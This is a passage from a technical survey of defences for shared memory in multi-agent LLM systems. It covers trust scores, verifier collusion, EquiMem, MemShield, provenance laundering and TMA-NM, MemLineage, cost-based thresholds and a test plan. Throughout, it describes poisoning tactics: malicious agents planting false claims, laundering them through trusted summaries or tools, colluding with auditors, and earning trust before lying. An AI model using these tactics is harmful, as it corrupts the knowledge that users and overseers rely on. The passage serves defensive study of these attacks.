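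The attacker may instead plant a false statement where an honest agent will read it. If the memory recorded what the agent read separately from the fact itself, an agent that accurately reported the text of a wiki page would keep its credit for that observation, even if the page's claim about a database turned out to be false.

### Influencing the verifier

All these remedies rely on the verifier. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes an attacker who plants instructions in both a security agent and the agent that audits it. The auditor then approves everything the security agent recommends.

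A corrupted check does more harm than a missed one. The earlier estimate of 50 false claims assumed that the system left nine out of ten unchecked. If it checked all of them and wrongly confirmed nine out of ten, the expected score after N false claims would be about

(51 + 0.9N)/(52 + N)

This never falls below 0.9, so the agent could go on lying indefinitely.

After an agent writes a claim, the system should choose a verifier at random from agents with a different owner and preferably a different model. It should also hide the writer's identity and score from the verifier. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* warns about interfaces that give agents with high scores gold badges and prominent positions while hiding other agents' contributions in panels that people rarely open. A reviewer who sees the score may approve the claim because of it, which would raise the score further.

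Hiding the writer's explanation as well would remove another source of influence, but it would make some claims harder to check and leave more outcomes undecided. For important claims, a tool that reads the configuration file directly leaves less room for persuasion than a second language model does.

### EquiMem: judging the update instead of the agent

If agents can manipulate their scores, a builder might prefer not to trust any agent. In *EQUIMEM*, Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026) assume that the writer may lie and the reviewers may collude, so their system, EquiMem, judges a proposed update by its effect on the memory.

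In a store that searches by meaning, EquiMem calculates two figures. The detection score falls if a new entry has unusually many close neighbours, since it would then appear in the results for many questions. The alignment score falls if the entry rearranges the results for questions that other agents were about to ask. EquiMem picks one pending question from each reviewer at random, so a reviewer can't choose a convenient one. It combines the figures as

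ρ = √(detection score × alignment score)

and accepts the entry if ρ is at least the running median for recently accepted entries. Entries with a low ρ also have less influence on later searches.

Meng and colleagues tested EquiMem with teams of six agents on four benchmarks, using three agent frameworks and four memory designs. EquiMem had the highest average score in every comparison. In one setup, teams using it answered 56.4% of questions that combine several facts, compared with 42.1% for teams using A-MemGuard and 32.3% for teams without a safeguard. With EquiMem, performance stayed within 2–5% of normal when one agent was malicious and within 9–16% when three were. With two other safeguards, performance fell by 19–35% when three agents were malicious. EquiMem needed no extra calls to a language model and added less than 5% to the running time.

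But an update can fit the memory well and still be false. If billing really moved to MongoDB, the first true report would change the search results about as much as a false one with the same wording. If the memory already contained several false MongoDB claims, the system might even accept another more readily than a correction.

EquiMem also gives each reviewer a credibility weight, a form of trust score that falls when the reviewer submits an invalid question and recovers when it submits valid ones. Meng and colleagues found that these weights made little difference normally but were decisive under attack. The weights measure whether a reviewer's questions are well formed, not whether the reviewer is honest.

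The printed formula for this type of memory is also flawed because it divides the weighted disturbance by the number of reviewers, instead of the sum of their weights, before subtracting it from 1. If five reviewers' questions each show a disturbance of 0.4, the alignment score is 0.60. If two of the reviewers lose all their credibility, the score rises to 0.76, although the update hasn't changed. Dividing by the sum of the weights would keep it at 0.60.

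### MemShield: looking for coordination

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for signs that several retrieved memories belong to one campaign. For each set of search results, MemShield calculates

- the share of pairs written close together in time
- the overlap between writers, which is 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries
- the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session name

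In one example, a single writer added three of the four retrieved entries within four seconds in one session. The three figures for this set are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, which are enough for MemShield to flag it without using a language model. If the figures don't lead to a flag, a language model judges each entry.

Across 48 test setups, MemShield detected 99% of coordinated attacks on average, compared with 38% for the language-model judge alone. It also made 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. The false-alarm rate is less clear because Deshmukh and Das report in their abstract that it stayed within a bound of about 8.2%, but the presentation slides give an average of 9.6%.

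MemShield's detection fell to 73% when the attacker rotated writers and to 47% when it disguised all three signals. MemShield is not designed to detect a single false entry, so it does not cover an agent that builds a good record and then writes one.

Honest entries can also look coordinated. If the deployment agent logs three readings of the configuration file during one session, they have the same pattern of times, writers and tags as the attack in the example. Dropping them would remove the best evidence about the billing database. When entries like these are flagged, it would be better to count the three readings as one and reread the file.

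## How a false claim borrows trust from agents and tools that relay it

A poisoning agent doesn't need a good trust score if a trusted agent repeats its claim. Suppose the deployment agent, which has 18 confirmed and 2 refuted claims, saves something it read on a web page. If the memory records only which agent saved the claim, the claim will look like the deployment agent's own knowledge. Laundering means passing a claim through a trusted agent or tool so that its untrusted origin no longer shows.

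### Three laundering channels

Louck names three channels through which untrusted content can lose its origin:

- self-summarisation, where an agent paraphrases what it read into a note of its own
- trusted-tool echo, where a trusted tool returns content that an attacker controls
- manufactured corroboration, where an attacker plants several untrusted items that agree

Manufactured corroboration needs several items, which copy detection may recognise. A summary or a tool echo can launder a single item.

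Suppose the system has quarantined the poisoning agent's MongoDB claim, so the agent adds the claim to the company wiki instead. The deployment agent reads the page while planning a backup and saves a note: "Billing runs on MongoDB, so use the MongoDB backup tools." The deployment agent has summarized the page honestly, but its note doesn't mention the wiki.

A tool can also relay the claim. Suppose the company's service catalogue copies its database field from the wiki every night. The deployment agent queries the catalogue, and the output contains the word MongoDB. If the builder has classed the catalogue as a tool that inspects services directly, the log now supports labelling the claim as observed.

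The table applies the combined formula for belief weight to each route. The last column shows how many reports by that route would overturn odds of 526 to 1 in favor of PostgreSQL, if the system treats the reports as independent.

| Route of the MongoDB claim | Recorded tier | Belief weight | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the poisoning agent | Unsupported | 0.50 | No number is enough |
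| Summarised from the wiki by the deployment agent | Reported | 0.66 | 10 |
| Returned by the catalogue to the deployment agent | Observed | 0.83 | 5 |

Summaries can very often drop the source of a claim. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had language models condense an agent's observations into memories. In one example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a workflow, and the memory describes it as the user's own workflow. On scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history or with similar authority. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and their instructions didn't mention tracking sources, so the rate could be lower in other setups.

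### The laundering test in Nous

The cap on reliability in Nous stopped an attack of 50 false reports when they came through a channel with a provenance value of 0.2. Singh then sent the same reports through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data. Attack success returned to 100% when the reports received the tool's high value, but fell back to zero when they kept the low value of their original channel. The small coding assistant showed the same two results with the false report of a migration to MongoDB.

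In computer security, carrying an "untrusted" label along with data is called taint tracking. Singh describes it as a requirement of the defence but did not build it. The test supplied the correct label, so it shows how much the label helps but not how a system could determine the label from a tool's output.

### Fixing authority to the origin

Louck's design, TMA-NM, tries to make laundering useless by tying an item's authority to where its content first came from. When an agent writes an item, a monitor labels its origin and fixes its permitted use. Content from the user or a trusted tool may drive actions, an agent's own notes may be used only as information, and untrusted outside content has no authority.

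Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, however well an agent rewrites it, so the deployment agent's note about MongoDB would keep the wiki's untrusted label. This is another minimum rule, under which a claim is trusted no more than its least trusted source.

Only the user or two independent trusted parties can give authority to an untrusted value. The two parties must have separate cryptographic identities and administrators, and no shared upstream source. A wiki and a catalogue that copies it would not qualify.

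The user's authorisation works once and only for the specified tool, value and amount, so an attacker can't get approval for one action and substitute another. The monitor records each decision in a log that shows any later tampering.

The catalogue exposes a gap in this design. The monitor can't inspect what happens inside a tool, so it checks what the agent passes in. It marks the output as trusted if the tool is on a list of authoritative sources and all the inputs are trusted. The agent's query contains only the name of the billing service. The wiki's text entered the catalogue the night before, so it isn't among the inputs the monitor checks. If the catalogue is on the list, its answer counts as trusted.

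Louck acknowledges that a compromised trusted tool is the main remaining risk and presents the two-party rule as a way to limit the damage. But the published algorithm applies that rule only when a retrieved untrusted item supports the value. If the catalogue is the only source, the algorithm allows the action immediately. A builder should keep any tool that copies from openly editable sources off the list, and require a second source for risky actions even when the first is trusted.

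Xu and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a trusted tool that reads outside data passes on the label of the least trusted data it read. This rule would cover the catalogue only if the catalogue recorded where each field came from.

### What the three theorems establish

Louck ranks labels as untrusted < agent < trusted. Let D(x) be the label that a defence gives to item x, and let τ be any sequence of laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some x and τ,

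D(τ(x)) > D(x)

In other words, laundering can raise the label without any trusted party's consent. A system is secure, in this model, if no untrusted item can cause a consequential action without support from enough independent trusted parties or a fresh user authorisation. The three theorems are:

1. A defence is malleable, and the system can reach an insecure state, if the defence decides from an item's content or from a lineage link inferred from that content.
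2. Without a fixed origin recorded at writing, the system can reach an insecure state.
3. With authority tied to origin and the rules above for raising it, the system stays secure in every state it can reach.

Louck verified these results with a model checker, a program that explores every possible state, for a memory with three slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. The check of the third theorem covered 3,270 states. Louck also used the checker to show that no single step leads out of a defined set of safe states, and argued by hand that this holds for a memory of any size. There is no full machine-checked proof for larger systems yet.

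The guarantee still depends on correct origin labels from authenticated channels, and it covers only one agent's memory. Agents that share a memory would need to keep the labels attached when one agent's output becomes another's input.

The first theorem covers only links that a paraphrase can erase, so it doesn't rule out lineage as a defence. Louck notes that a lineage system would resist laundering if it carried the original source along in a form that nobody could alter, but classes such a system as a version of TMA-NM.

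### The benchmark results

Louck compared TMA-NM with four alternatives on eight language models. The attacks were attempts to trigger consequential actions such as payments, settings changes and data transfers. The table gives percentages, and the laundering column averages all three channels.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed | Uncorroborated legitimate actions allowed without asking |
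|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust score based on content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Lineage | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The content-based score stopped every direct attack but did no better against laundering than no defence at all. Adjusting its strictness wouldn't have solved this. In a separate test with three models, a language model rated each memory for malice. The strictest threshold stopped all the laundered attacks but also blocked every legitimate action. The threshold that allowed every legitimate action let through 25.9% of the attacks.

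TMA-NM's zeros are less surprising than they look, because the benchmark gave the monitor correct labels and the rule forbids exactly the events that counted as successful attacks. A trial with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, is more informative. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without TMA-NM and in none with it, because the monitor kept a separate record of origins that Mem0's rewriting couldn't affect.

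Another test let the attacker control trusted parties. One compromised party wasn't enough to pass the two-party rule, but with two independent ones, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three parties brought the success rate back to zero. If the two compromised parties shared an administrator, the system blocked the attack only when it had information about the connection.

### MemLineage: following influence from note to note

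When an agent writes a note after reading ten memories, only one of them may have influenced the note. Ouyang and Hou (2026) try to measure this influence in *Memlineage*. They start with three classes of source: trusted (such as the user's instructions), semi-trusted (such as audited tools) and external (such as web pages and messages from agents outside the operator's control). A new note gets a derived label based on its parents, which are the memories the agent had in view when writing it.

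Each parent has a weight w between 0 and 1 for its influence on the note. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, with derived-trusted at 1 and derived-untrusted at 2. The rule is

level of the note = highest level among parents with w > τ

where τ is a threshold that the builder chooses. An untrusted label therefore persists along a chain for as long as every link is stronger than τ.

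But agents may reword a claim several times, and each link can be weaker than the last. Ouyang and Hou simulated weights that start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% at each step:

| Step in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the link | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With τ = 0.5, the wiki's label would last through two rewordings. At the third, no parent would be above the threshold, and MemLineage trusts such notes by default. The MongoDB claim would then have a more trusted label than the page it came from. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 if chains can have five steps. They also say that a builder can make the default untrusted, but that this causes more false alarms.

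MemLineage stopped all three attacks in scripted tests. A system that only checked signatures stopped just one, because an agent's signature on a laundered note is still valid. The scripts fixed the agent's behaviour, so these results show that the rules work as designed but not how often they would help. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

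The 47% in Louck's benchmark may make MemLineage look worse than it is, because the figure is for a lineage system that loses the link when an agent summarises. MemLineage's main tests used its simplest setting, which gives every memory in view a weight of 1, so rewording can't weaken the link. But a stricter default alone wouldn't have been enough. When Louck made the lineage system refuse actions with unclear lineage, the success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to zero, but the rate for attacks through tool echoes stayed at 74%. The system also refused every legitimate action with unclear lineage.

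### Grading every link in the chain

A claim can come from a good source and become false when it is relayed. If a careless agent reads "PostgreSQL" in the configuration file and writes "MySQL", checking only the claim's origin won't reveal the error. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) addresses this problem with a method from Islamic scholarship. After the Prophet Muhammad's death in 632, scholars had to judge reports about him that had passed through many people. They attached the full chain of narrators, the isnād, to each report and graded each narrator, a discipline called rijāl.

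In Raja's framework, a narrator can be a source, a program, a particular version of a language model or a person. Each narrator has a separate grade for each subject: reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. A chain of narrators gets the grade of its worst narrator, and a chain with a missing link can't be graded better than weak. Independent chains can raise a claim's grade, but not if all of them are weak. The system checks the claim's content separately, then serves the claim, sends it for review or quarantines it.

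Raja relaxes the worst-narrator rule for steps in which a model combines information. An extraction program can only lose or damage what it receives, but a model with wider knowledge might repair an error. Such a step can raise a claim's grade, but only with corroboration and no higher than the model's own grade.

The worst-narrator rule doesn't account for the length of a chain. If ten agents each pass on a claim correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the claim survives intact only about 60% of the time, but the rule still gives the chain the worst agent's score of 0.95. Raja recognises a related problem when a claim passes through the same lossy step twice, but the released software doesn't yet apply a penalty for this.

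Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with artificial errors added. It quarantined every claim whose chain included a rejected narrator, and the audits recovered the correct grades for three of the four narrators. They missed the one with the highest error rate because it appeared too rarely in the grading sample. A poisoning agent that rarely writes could escape the same way. The framework also served at most 4.8% of the claims, mainly because its content checker couldn't assess most ordinary prose.

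### When the wrong party gets the blame

If a claim's origin is missing, an investigator can also reach the wrong conclusion about what caused a failure. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that shared a memory and wrote business reports together. The attack added one document that resembled a compliance policy, which led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules prohibit. A safety classifier trained to recognise memory poisoning found nothing in 508 checks.

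Ahad and colleagues describe four steps by which an attacker's document gains trust. The attacker writes it, the memory stores it without a source, later sessions retrieve it as company knowledge, and the agents comply. They then applied a published method for finding the cause of agent failures to 64 cases, and it identified the model as the cause in all of them. A company that acted on this diagnosis would retrain the model and leave the document in place, so the failure would return. Ahad and colleagues call this problem the Misattribution Gap.

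They also argue formally that a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same session logs as a sound model with a poisoned one. This limits what an audit of the model can prove, but the logs may still contain useful leads. In 59 of 65 cases, the agents cited the planted document as their authority in their written reasoning. An investigator who followed that citation could have examined the document and tested its effect.

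Ahad and colleagues tested three remedies. The first stores the source label with the document in the database, which blocked the attack in 107 of 110 cases. An earlier system that kept labels only within a session lost them in 101 of the 110 cases, and the attack succeeded each time. The second remedy looks for memories that influence an unusually broad range of searches. The third checks whether a failure depended on a particular memory being present, and it identified the responsible entry in 87.5% of cases with no false alarms.

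### Who should lose trust?

Suppose a fresh reading of the configuration file shows that billing still uses PostgreSQL. The poisoning agent had written on the wiki that billing uses MongoDB, and the deployment agent repeated the claim. The system should lower both agents' trust scores, so that the poisoning agent is penalised for introducing the false claim and agents that relay claims have a reason to check them first.

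A claim's lineage lets the system compare each step with the one before it. If the wiki page listed PostgreSQL and the deployment agent reported MongoDB, the agent made the error. If the agent repeated the page accurately, the error came from the page or an earlier source. When the agent names its source but states the claim with more certainty than the source did, the system can split the penalty for a refuted claim between them according to how much certainty each added.

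For example, the wiki's editor might write that billing "may have moved" to MongoDB, with a stated confidence of 0.60, and the deployment agent might then write that it "has moved", at 0.95. With two possible databases, the neutral point is 0.50. The editor added 0.10 to that and the agent added another 0.35, so the editor takes 0.10/0.45 = 0.22 of the refutation and the agent takes 0.78. Nobody has tested this rule, but the table compares its result here with other cases, starting from the deployment agent's score of 0.864.

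| Wiki page | Deployment agent's claim | Editor's refutations | Agent's refutations | Agent's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Has moved to MongoDB" | "The wiki says billing has moved" | 1 | 0 | 0.864 |
| "May have moved to MongoDB" | "Billing has moved, according to the wiki" | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.834 |
| "Has moved to MongoDB" | "Billing has moved", with no source | 1 | 1 | 0.826 |
| "Uses PostgreSQL" | "The wiki says billing uses MongoDB" | 0 | 1 | 0.826 |

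In the third case, a full refutation counts against both parties because the agent presented the claim as its own knowledge. This gives agents a reason to name their sources. In the first case, the accurate quotation doesn't raise the agent's score, since an agent could otherwise build trust by copying pages.

The system should count only one refutation per agent for each original error. If the deployment agent had written 30 notes based on the wiki page and the system counted all of them, the agent's score would fall to 19/52 = 0.365. An attacker could then ruin an honest agent's record with one false page. The system should still use the lineage to find the notes and mark them for another check.

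A poisoning agent could exploit this leniency by planting falsehoods on the wiki and then quoting them accurately, and its trust score would never fall. Raja distinguishes a narrator's precision, which is how accurately it transmits information, from its integrity, which includes resistance to manipulation. A system could apply this distinction by keeping a second record of how often the sources an agent chooses turn out to be wrong. A poor record would be a reason to investigate but not proof of bad intent, because an honest agent may have to work with unreliable documents.

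### Does inherited distrust make the memory useless?

If every note inherits the worst label among the memories its writer could see, the untrusted label can spread quickly. Suppose 10% of a memory is untrusted and each search returns 15 entries at random. A search would then have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of returning at least one untrusted entry, so about 79% of new notes would be labeled untrusted. Once these notes made up half the memory, about 45% of it would be untrusted, and almost every search would return at least one untrusted entry.

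Xu and colleagues reduce the spread by applying the rule to each claim instead of the whole note. For example, a note might cite the configuration file for the claim that billing uses PostgreSQL and the wiki for the claim that the team plans to move. Only the claim about the move would inherit the wiki's label. This approach depends on identifying each claim's sources correctly. When the match is ambiguous, their system keeps all the possible sources and uses the label of the least trusted one.

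More importantly, agents can still use untrusted claims. Xu and colleagues let agents read outside content freely, but require the user's recorded confirmation for purchases, changes to credentials and other actions with outside effects. An agent could therefore tell an engineer about the wiki's claim about MongoDB, but couldn't run a migration script on that basis. Search should also keep permission to read a claim separate from permission to act on it. Ranking a claim lower because of its inherited label could hide evidence that is untrusted but true, as happened in the Aegis experiment.

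The evidence supports this separation if untrusted information can still gain authority in some way. When Louck removed that possibility from TMA-NM, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. In six banking tasks, Ouyang and Hou instead replaced an untrusted payment detail with one from a trusted bill. Agents completed five of the tasks this way, compared with four when the system refused the untrusted detail.

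An untrusted memory can still cause harm when it is only allowed to inform answers. Louck reports that untrusted memories still biased answers under every defence, including TMA-NM. An engineer who reads that billing uses MongoDB might write the faulty backup script by hand, and no check on the agent's actions would stop it. This is another reason to mention the wiki and the missing check in the answer itself.

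Frequent requests for confirmation are another drawback, since people may start approving them without reading. Louck hasn't measured how often two independent trusted sources are available in practice. For the billing database, reading the live configuration file and testing a connection might be enough, if different parties do each. The agents could then act on a real migration to MongoDB without a person approving each action.

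## Setting thresholds and testing the system

A builder has to decide how high a claim's belief weight must be before the system stores it, or before an agent acts on it. These thresholds depend on how much harm would come from relying on a false claim or losing a true one.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of relying on it if it is false, and L the cost of ignoring it if it is true. On average, relying on the claim costs (1 − p) × F and ignoring it costs p × L. These are equal when

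p = F/(F + L)

An agent should rely on the claim only if p is above this break-even point or, equivalently, if the claim's odds exceed F/L. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version that also allows for costs when the decision is right. Elkan notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Suppose an engineer asks which database billing uses. A wrong answer wastes 5 minutes, and with no answer the engineer spends 10 minutes searching, so the break-even point is 5/(5 + 10) = 0.33. Suppose instead that an agent wants to run a migration script that assumes PostgreSQL. If the assumption is false, repairing the data takes 200 hours. If it is true and the agent refuses to run the script, the team loses one hour. The break-even point is then 200/(200 + 1) = 0.995.

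Under the combined formula, with even starting odds, one confident observation from the deployment agent gives PostgreSQL a probability of 0.83. That is enough to answer the engineer but not to run the script. Three independent observations give 0.991, which is still too low, and four give 0.998.

Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. If a builder counts the engineer's 10 minutes both as a saving from answering and as a cost of not answering, the break-even point drops to 5/25 = 0.20.

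### When a check is worth its cost

An agent can often check a claim first. If a check costs c and is always right, checking is cheaper than relying on the claim when c < (1 − p) × F, and cheaper than ignoring it when c < p × L. This gives two thresholds:

- ignore the claim if p is below c/L
- rely on it if p is above 1 − c/F
- check it if p is in between

When F and L are both 1, this becomes Chow's rule from 1970, which Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. If a check takes so long that the two thresholds cross, the agent should use the break-even point instead. The table assumes that rereading the configuration file takes one minute.

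| Action | F | L | Break-even point | Check if p is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the engineer | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.33 | 0.10 and 0.80 |
| Run the migration script | 200 hours | 1 hour | 0.995 | 0.017 and 0.9999 |

Even after four observations, the agent should reread the file before it runs the script. A builder who uses tiers instead of scores can compare the thresholds with the share of each tier's claims that past checks confirmed. With illustrative shares of 0.9 for observed claims and 0.7 for reported ones, an agent could answer the engineer from an observed claim but should check a reported one.

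The same calculation works for storage. If ten agents will each use a claim to answer one engineer, F and L both become ten times larger. The break-even point stays at 0.33, but a check is now worthwhile over a wider range, from 0.01 to 0.98. Claims that many agents will read are therefore worth quarantining until someone checks them. If nobody can check a claim, such as one about a team's plans, the system can store it if it scores above 0.33, but use it only in answers. A storage threshold of 0.995, set to protect the migration script, would keep out most of what the engineers want to know.

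*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) extends this reasoning to checks that can be wrong. A check is worthless if no result would change the agent's decision. For example, if a check is right 90% of the time, a confirmation multiplies the odds by 9. After one observation from the deployment agent, that would raise the odds of PostgreSQL from 4.8 to 43, far below the 200 that the script needs. The agent should therefore refuse without running the check, unless it can also run a second, independent one, since two confirmations would raise the odds to 388. The paper's system, AMV-Guard, looks two checks ahead to find such pairs.

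Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard on 640 cases from ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. AMV-Guard approved 44.2% of proposed actions, including all the safe ones, and had a harmful approval rate of zero. A policy of checking everything approved 62.7% and had a harmful approval rate of 23.7%, although it used about 60% more resources for checking. Things still went wrong with AMV-Guard, which had a rate of 7.0% on the paper's separate measure of "raw harm".

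Some admission gates set their thresholds without considering how harmful a mistake would be. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) learns its threshold from data. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) offers a threshold that rises linearly as the memory fills, for cases where a builder can't tune it. If the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, a claim scoring 0.6 would get in when the memory was 20% full but not when it was 30% full, even though the harm from a mistake hadn't changed. A poisoning agent could also keep true claims out by filling the memory with trivial ones.

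### A trust threshold that failed in both directions

All these thresholds depend on a score of 0.9 meaning that the claim is true about 90% of the time. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when scores are miscalibrated. They studied an agent that answers questions about patient records. All hospital staff share its memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who tries to plant instructions such as "Refer patient A to patient B", so that later questions about one patient return another's data.

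The defence gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1. A guard model first rates whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer is correct. The system then adjusts the score by comparing the answer with the dataset's answer key (which a deployed system would not have), looking for dangerous code and known poisoning phrases, and optionally rerunning the code in isolation. It stores the memory only if the score is high enough and no critical check has failed.

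When the agent searches its memory, the system lowers each stored score according to the memory's age. It leaves out memories whose reduced score is below a threshold, blocks known poisoning phrases again, and ranks the rest by similarity and trust.

Sunil and colleagues ran 101 poisoned queries with each of two models, using the same model as agent and guard.

| | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
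|---|---|---|
| Candidate memories | 23 | 151 |
| Stored | 0 | 82 |
| Poisoned memories among those stored | 0 | 54 |
| Scores of stored memories | – | All 1.0 |
| Scores of rejected memories | 0 to 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.40 |

The defence was so strict with GPT-4o mini that the memory stayed empty, and so loose with Gemini that two-thirds of the stored memories were poisoned. Sunil and colleagues conclude that builders need to calibrate the threshold carefully, but that probably wouldn't have been enough. With Gemini, the guard wrongly gave the poison the highest possible score, so every threshold between 0.40 and 1.0 would have stored the same 82 memories.

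Neither run tested the decay. The first left nothing in memory to decay. In the second, a simulated search with a threshold of 0.5 removed none of the 82 memories. Decay also lowers the scores of true and false memories alike. If scores halved every 30 days, a poisoned memory with a score of 1.0 would stay above 0.5 for a month, while a true memory with a score of 0.6 would drop out after eight days.

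### The Price of Safety

Most traffic in a company's memory is honest, so a builder also needs to know how much a defence harms performance when nobody attacks. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik compared four defences with an undefended agent on the first 150 turns of five LoCoMo conversations. Bhowmik asked the agent 255 questions, 55 of which could not be answered from the conversation, and ran every condition three times with the same model, memory system and grading.

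Sanitisation blocks turns that match any of eight suspicious phrases. The provenance check blocks turns that didn't come from the user. Anomaly detection uses a language model to check whether each turn is suspicious before the system stores anything from it. The reranker is the gate described earlier, in which a model evaluates each retrieved memory separately.

| Defence | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval | Extra tokens | Turns blocked or memories dropped |
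|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | Includes zero | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | Includes zero | 0% | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | +0.4 to +9.1 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Reranker | +0.6 | −2.6 to +3.8 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| All four | +4.7 | +0.1 to +9.4 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

The accuracy figures cover the 200 answerable questions. Bhowmik doesn't treat the 4.7-point gain as a benefit, because blocking one turn changes what the system extracts from later ones. Stores can differ greatly even without a defence. In one conversation, accuracy rose by 9.1 points with the provenance check, although the check blocked nothing.

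An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. In that version, the reranker condition used a different model from the baseline for both reranking and answering. Bhowmik later tested that model without any defence and found that the model change accounted for 2.9 of those points.

Some of the reranker's mistakes also did not show up in accuracy. Of the 48 unjustified drops in the audit, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, but only three of these turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The agent usually had other memories to rely on. A shared memory may hold only one reading of the billing configuration file, so dropping that reading could do more harm.

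The provenance result is weak evidence about shared memory, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from. The system treated every turn as the user's, so the check had nothing to block. In a memory written mostly by other agents, the same rule would block most of the content. The token figures may also be too low for shared memory, since the reranker makes one call for every memory retrieved, and every search adds to its token use.

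### Checking trust scores against later outcomes

A calibration check shows whether scores can be used as probabilities. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, a builder can set the threshold directly from the costs if the model is calibrated and the data are representative.

The builder saves the writer's trust score when a claim is written, because the outcome of a later check will change the score. The builder then draws a random sample of claims and has an independent verifier check them. The table shows an invented result for 300 claims.

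| Trust score at writing | Average score | Claims checked | Expected to be true | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 62 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 77 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 81 |

The gaps in the first two rows could be due to chance. In the last row, chance would rarely produce fewer than about 90 confirmed claims, so the highest scores are too high. The average gap over the three rows is only about 6 points, which would hide the problem in the highest scores, where it matters most. For an action with F = 9 and L = 1, the break-even point is 0.90, so an agent would rely on a claim with a score of 0.95. If only 81% of such claims are true, the average loss from relying on them is 0.19 × 9 = 1.71, about twice the 0.81 from ignoring them.

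The builder should repeat the check for belief weights and for the probabilities from combined reports. Elkan notes that methods that multiply evidence as if it were independent tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, even when they rank cases correctly. Odds of 526 to 1 from four reports could be too extreme for this reason.

The verifier has to check the claim itself, not only whether the task succeeded. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack called MIMPA, in which a malicious agent plants misleading advice during a task that the team completes successfully. The memory then stores the advice as part of a successful experience. If the builder counted every statement from a successful task as confirmed, the misleading advice would raise the malicious agent's trust score, and the calibration table would still look good.

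Calibration can also fail when the share of false claims changes. Suppose a builder calibrates the system when 95% of new claims are true, and an attack then lowers that share to 60%. A claim that had a 0.90 probability of being true would now have a probability of only 0.42, by Elkan's formula for a change in base rate. This assumes that the new false claims look like the old ones, but a poisoning agent would try to make them look more credible.

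### The test plan

Calibration needs real claims and time for checks. The other four tests can run on a copy of the memory before launch.

| Test | Set-up | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Random checks of stored claims | Share confirmed at each score | High scores are confirmed less often than they predict |
| Clean run | No attack, with the defence on and off | Accuracy, true claims refused or hidden, extra tokens | Correct answers or relevant claims disappear |
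| Poison run | False claims worded like the questions | Accuracy as a share of clean accuracy, and false claims admitted | Accuracy falls, even if few answers repeat the false claims |
| Low-tier evidence | No attack, but the true evidence has a low tier | Share of the evidence that reaches the reader | The reader says it doesn't know |
| Earned trust | The attacker writes true claims, then false ones | False claims readable before the system blocks the attacker | The number grows with the attacker's good record |

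The clean run should test the same model with and without the defence on several separately built stores, so that the builder can compare any change in accuracy with the ordinary variation between stores. Someone who doesn't know which answers changed should also inspect a sample of the dropped claims.

The poison run should start with a memory that already contains true claims. When Sunil and colleagues attacked an empty memory without their defence, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o mini. It succeeded about 7% of the time when six legitimate memories were already stored. Retrieving ten memories per question instead of three raised the rate to 38%, so the test should use the same search settings as the live system.

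Asking the same questions in every condition makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 120 questions, the defence corrects 12 wrong answers and makes 3 correct answers wrong. McNemar's test, which *Utility Under Attack* uses, is based only on these 15 changes. If the defence made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. Karunanidhi also recorded the identifier of every planted memory, to reset the store to the same state before the next test.

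In the low-tier run, the builder assigns the true evidence a low tier it might have in practice, such as "reported" for a correct wiki page about a migration. The large trust weight that helped Aegis against poison would fail this run.

In the earned-trust run, a builder should count the false claims that other agents could read. *SuperLocalMemory* reports how far its attacker's score fell, but not how many bad writes the memory accepted before blocking the attacker. The builder can repeat the run with attackers that make 10, 50 and 100 good claims before lying, and include a version in which the attacker tells only one important lie.

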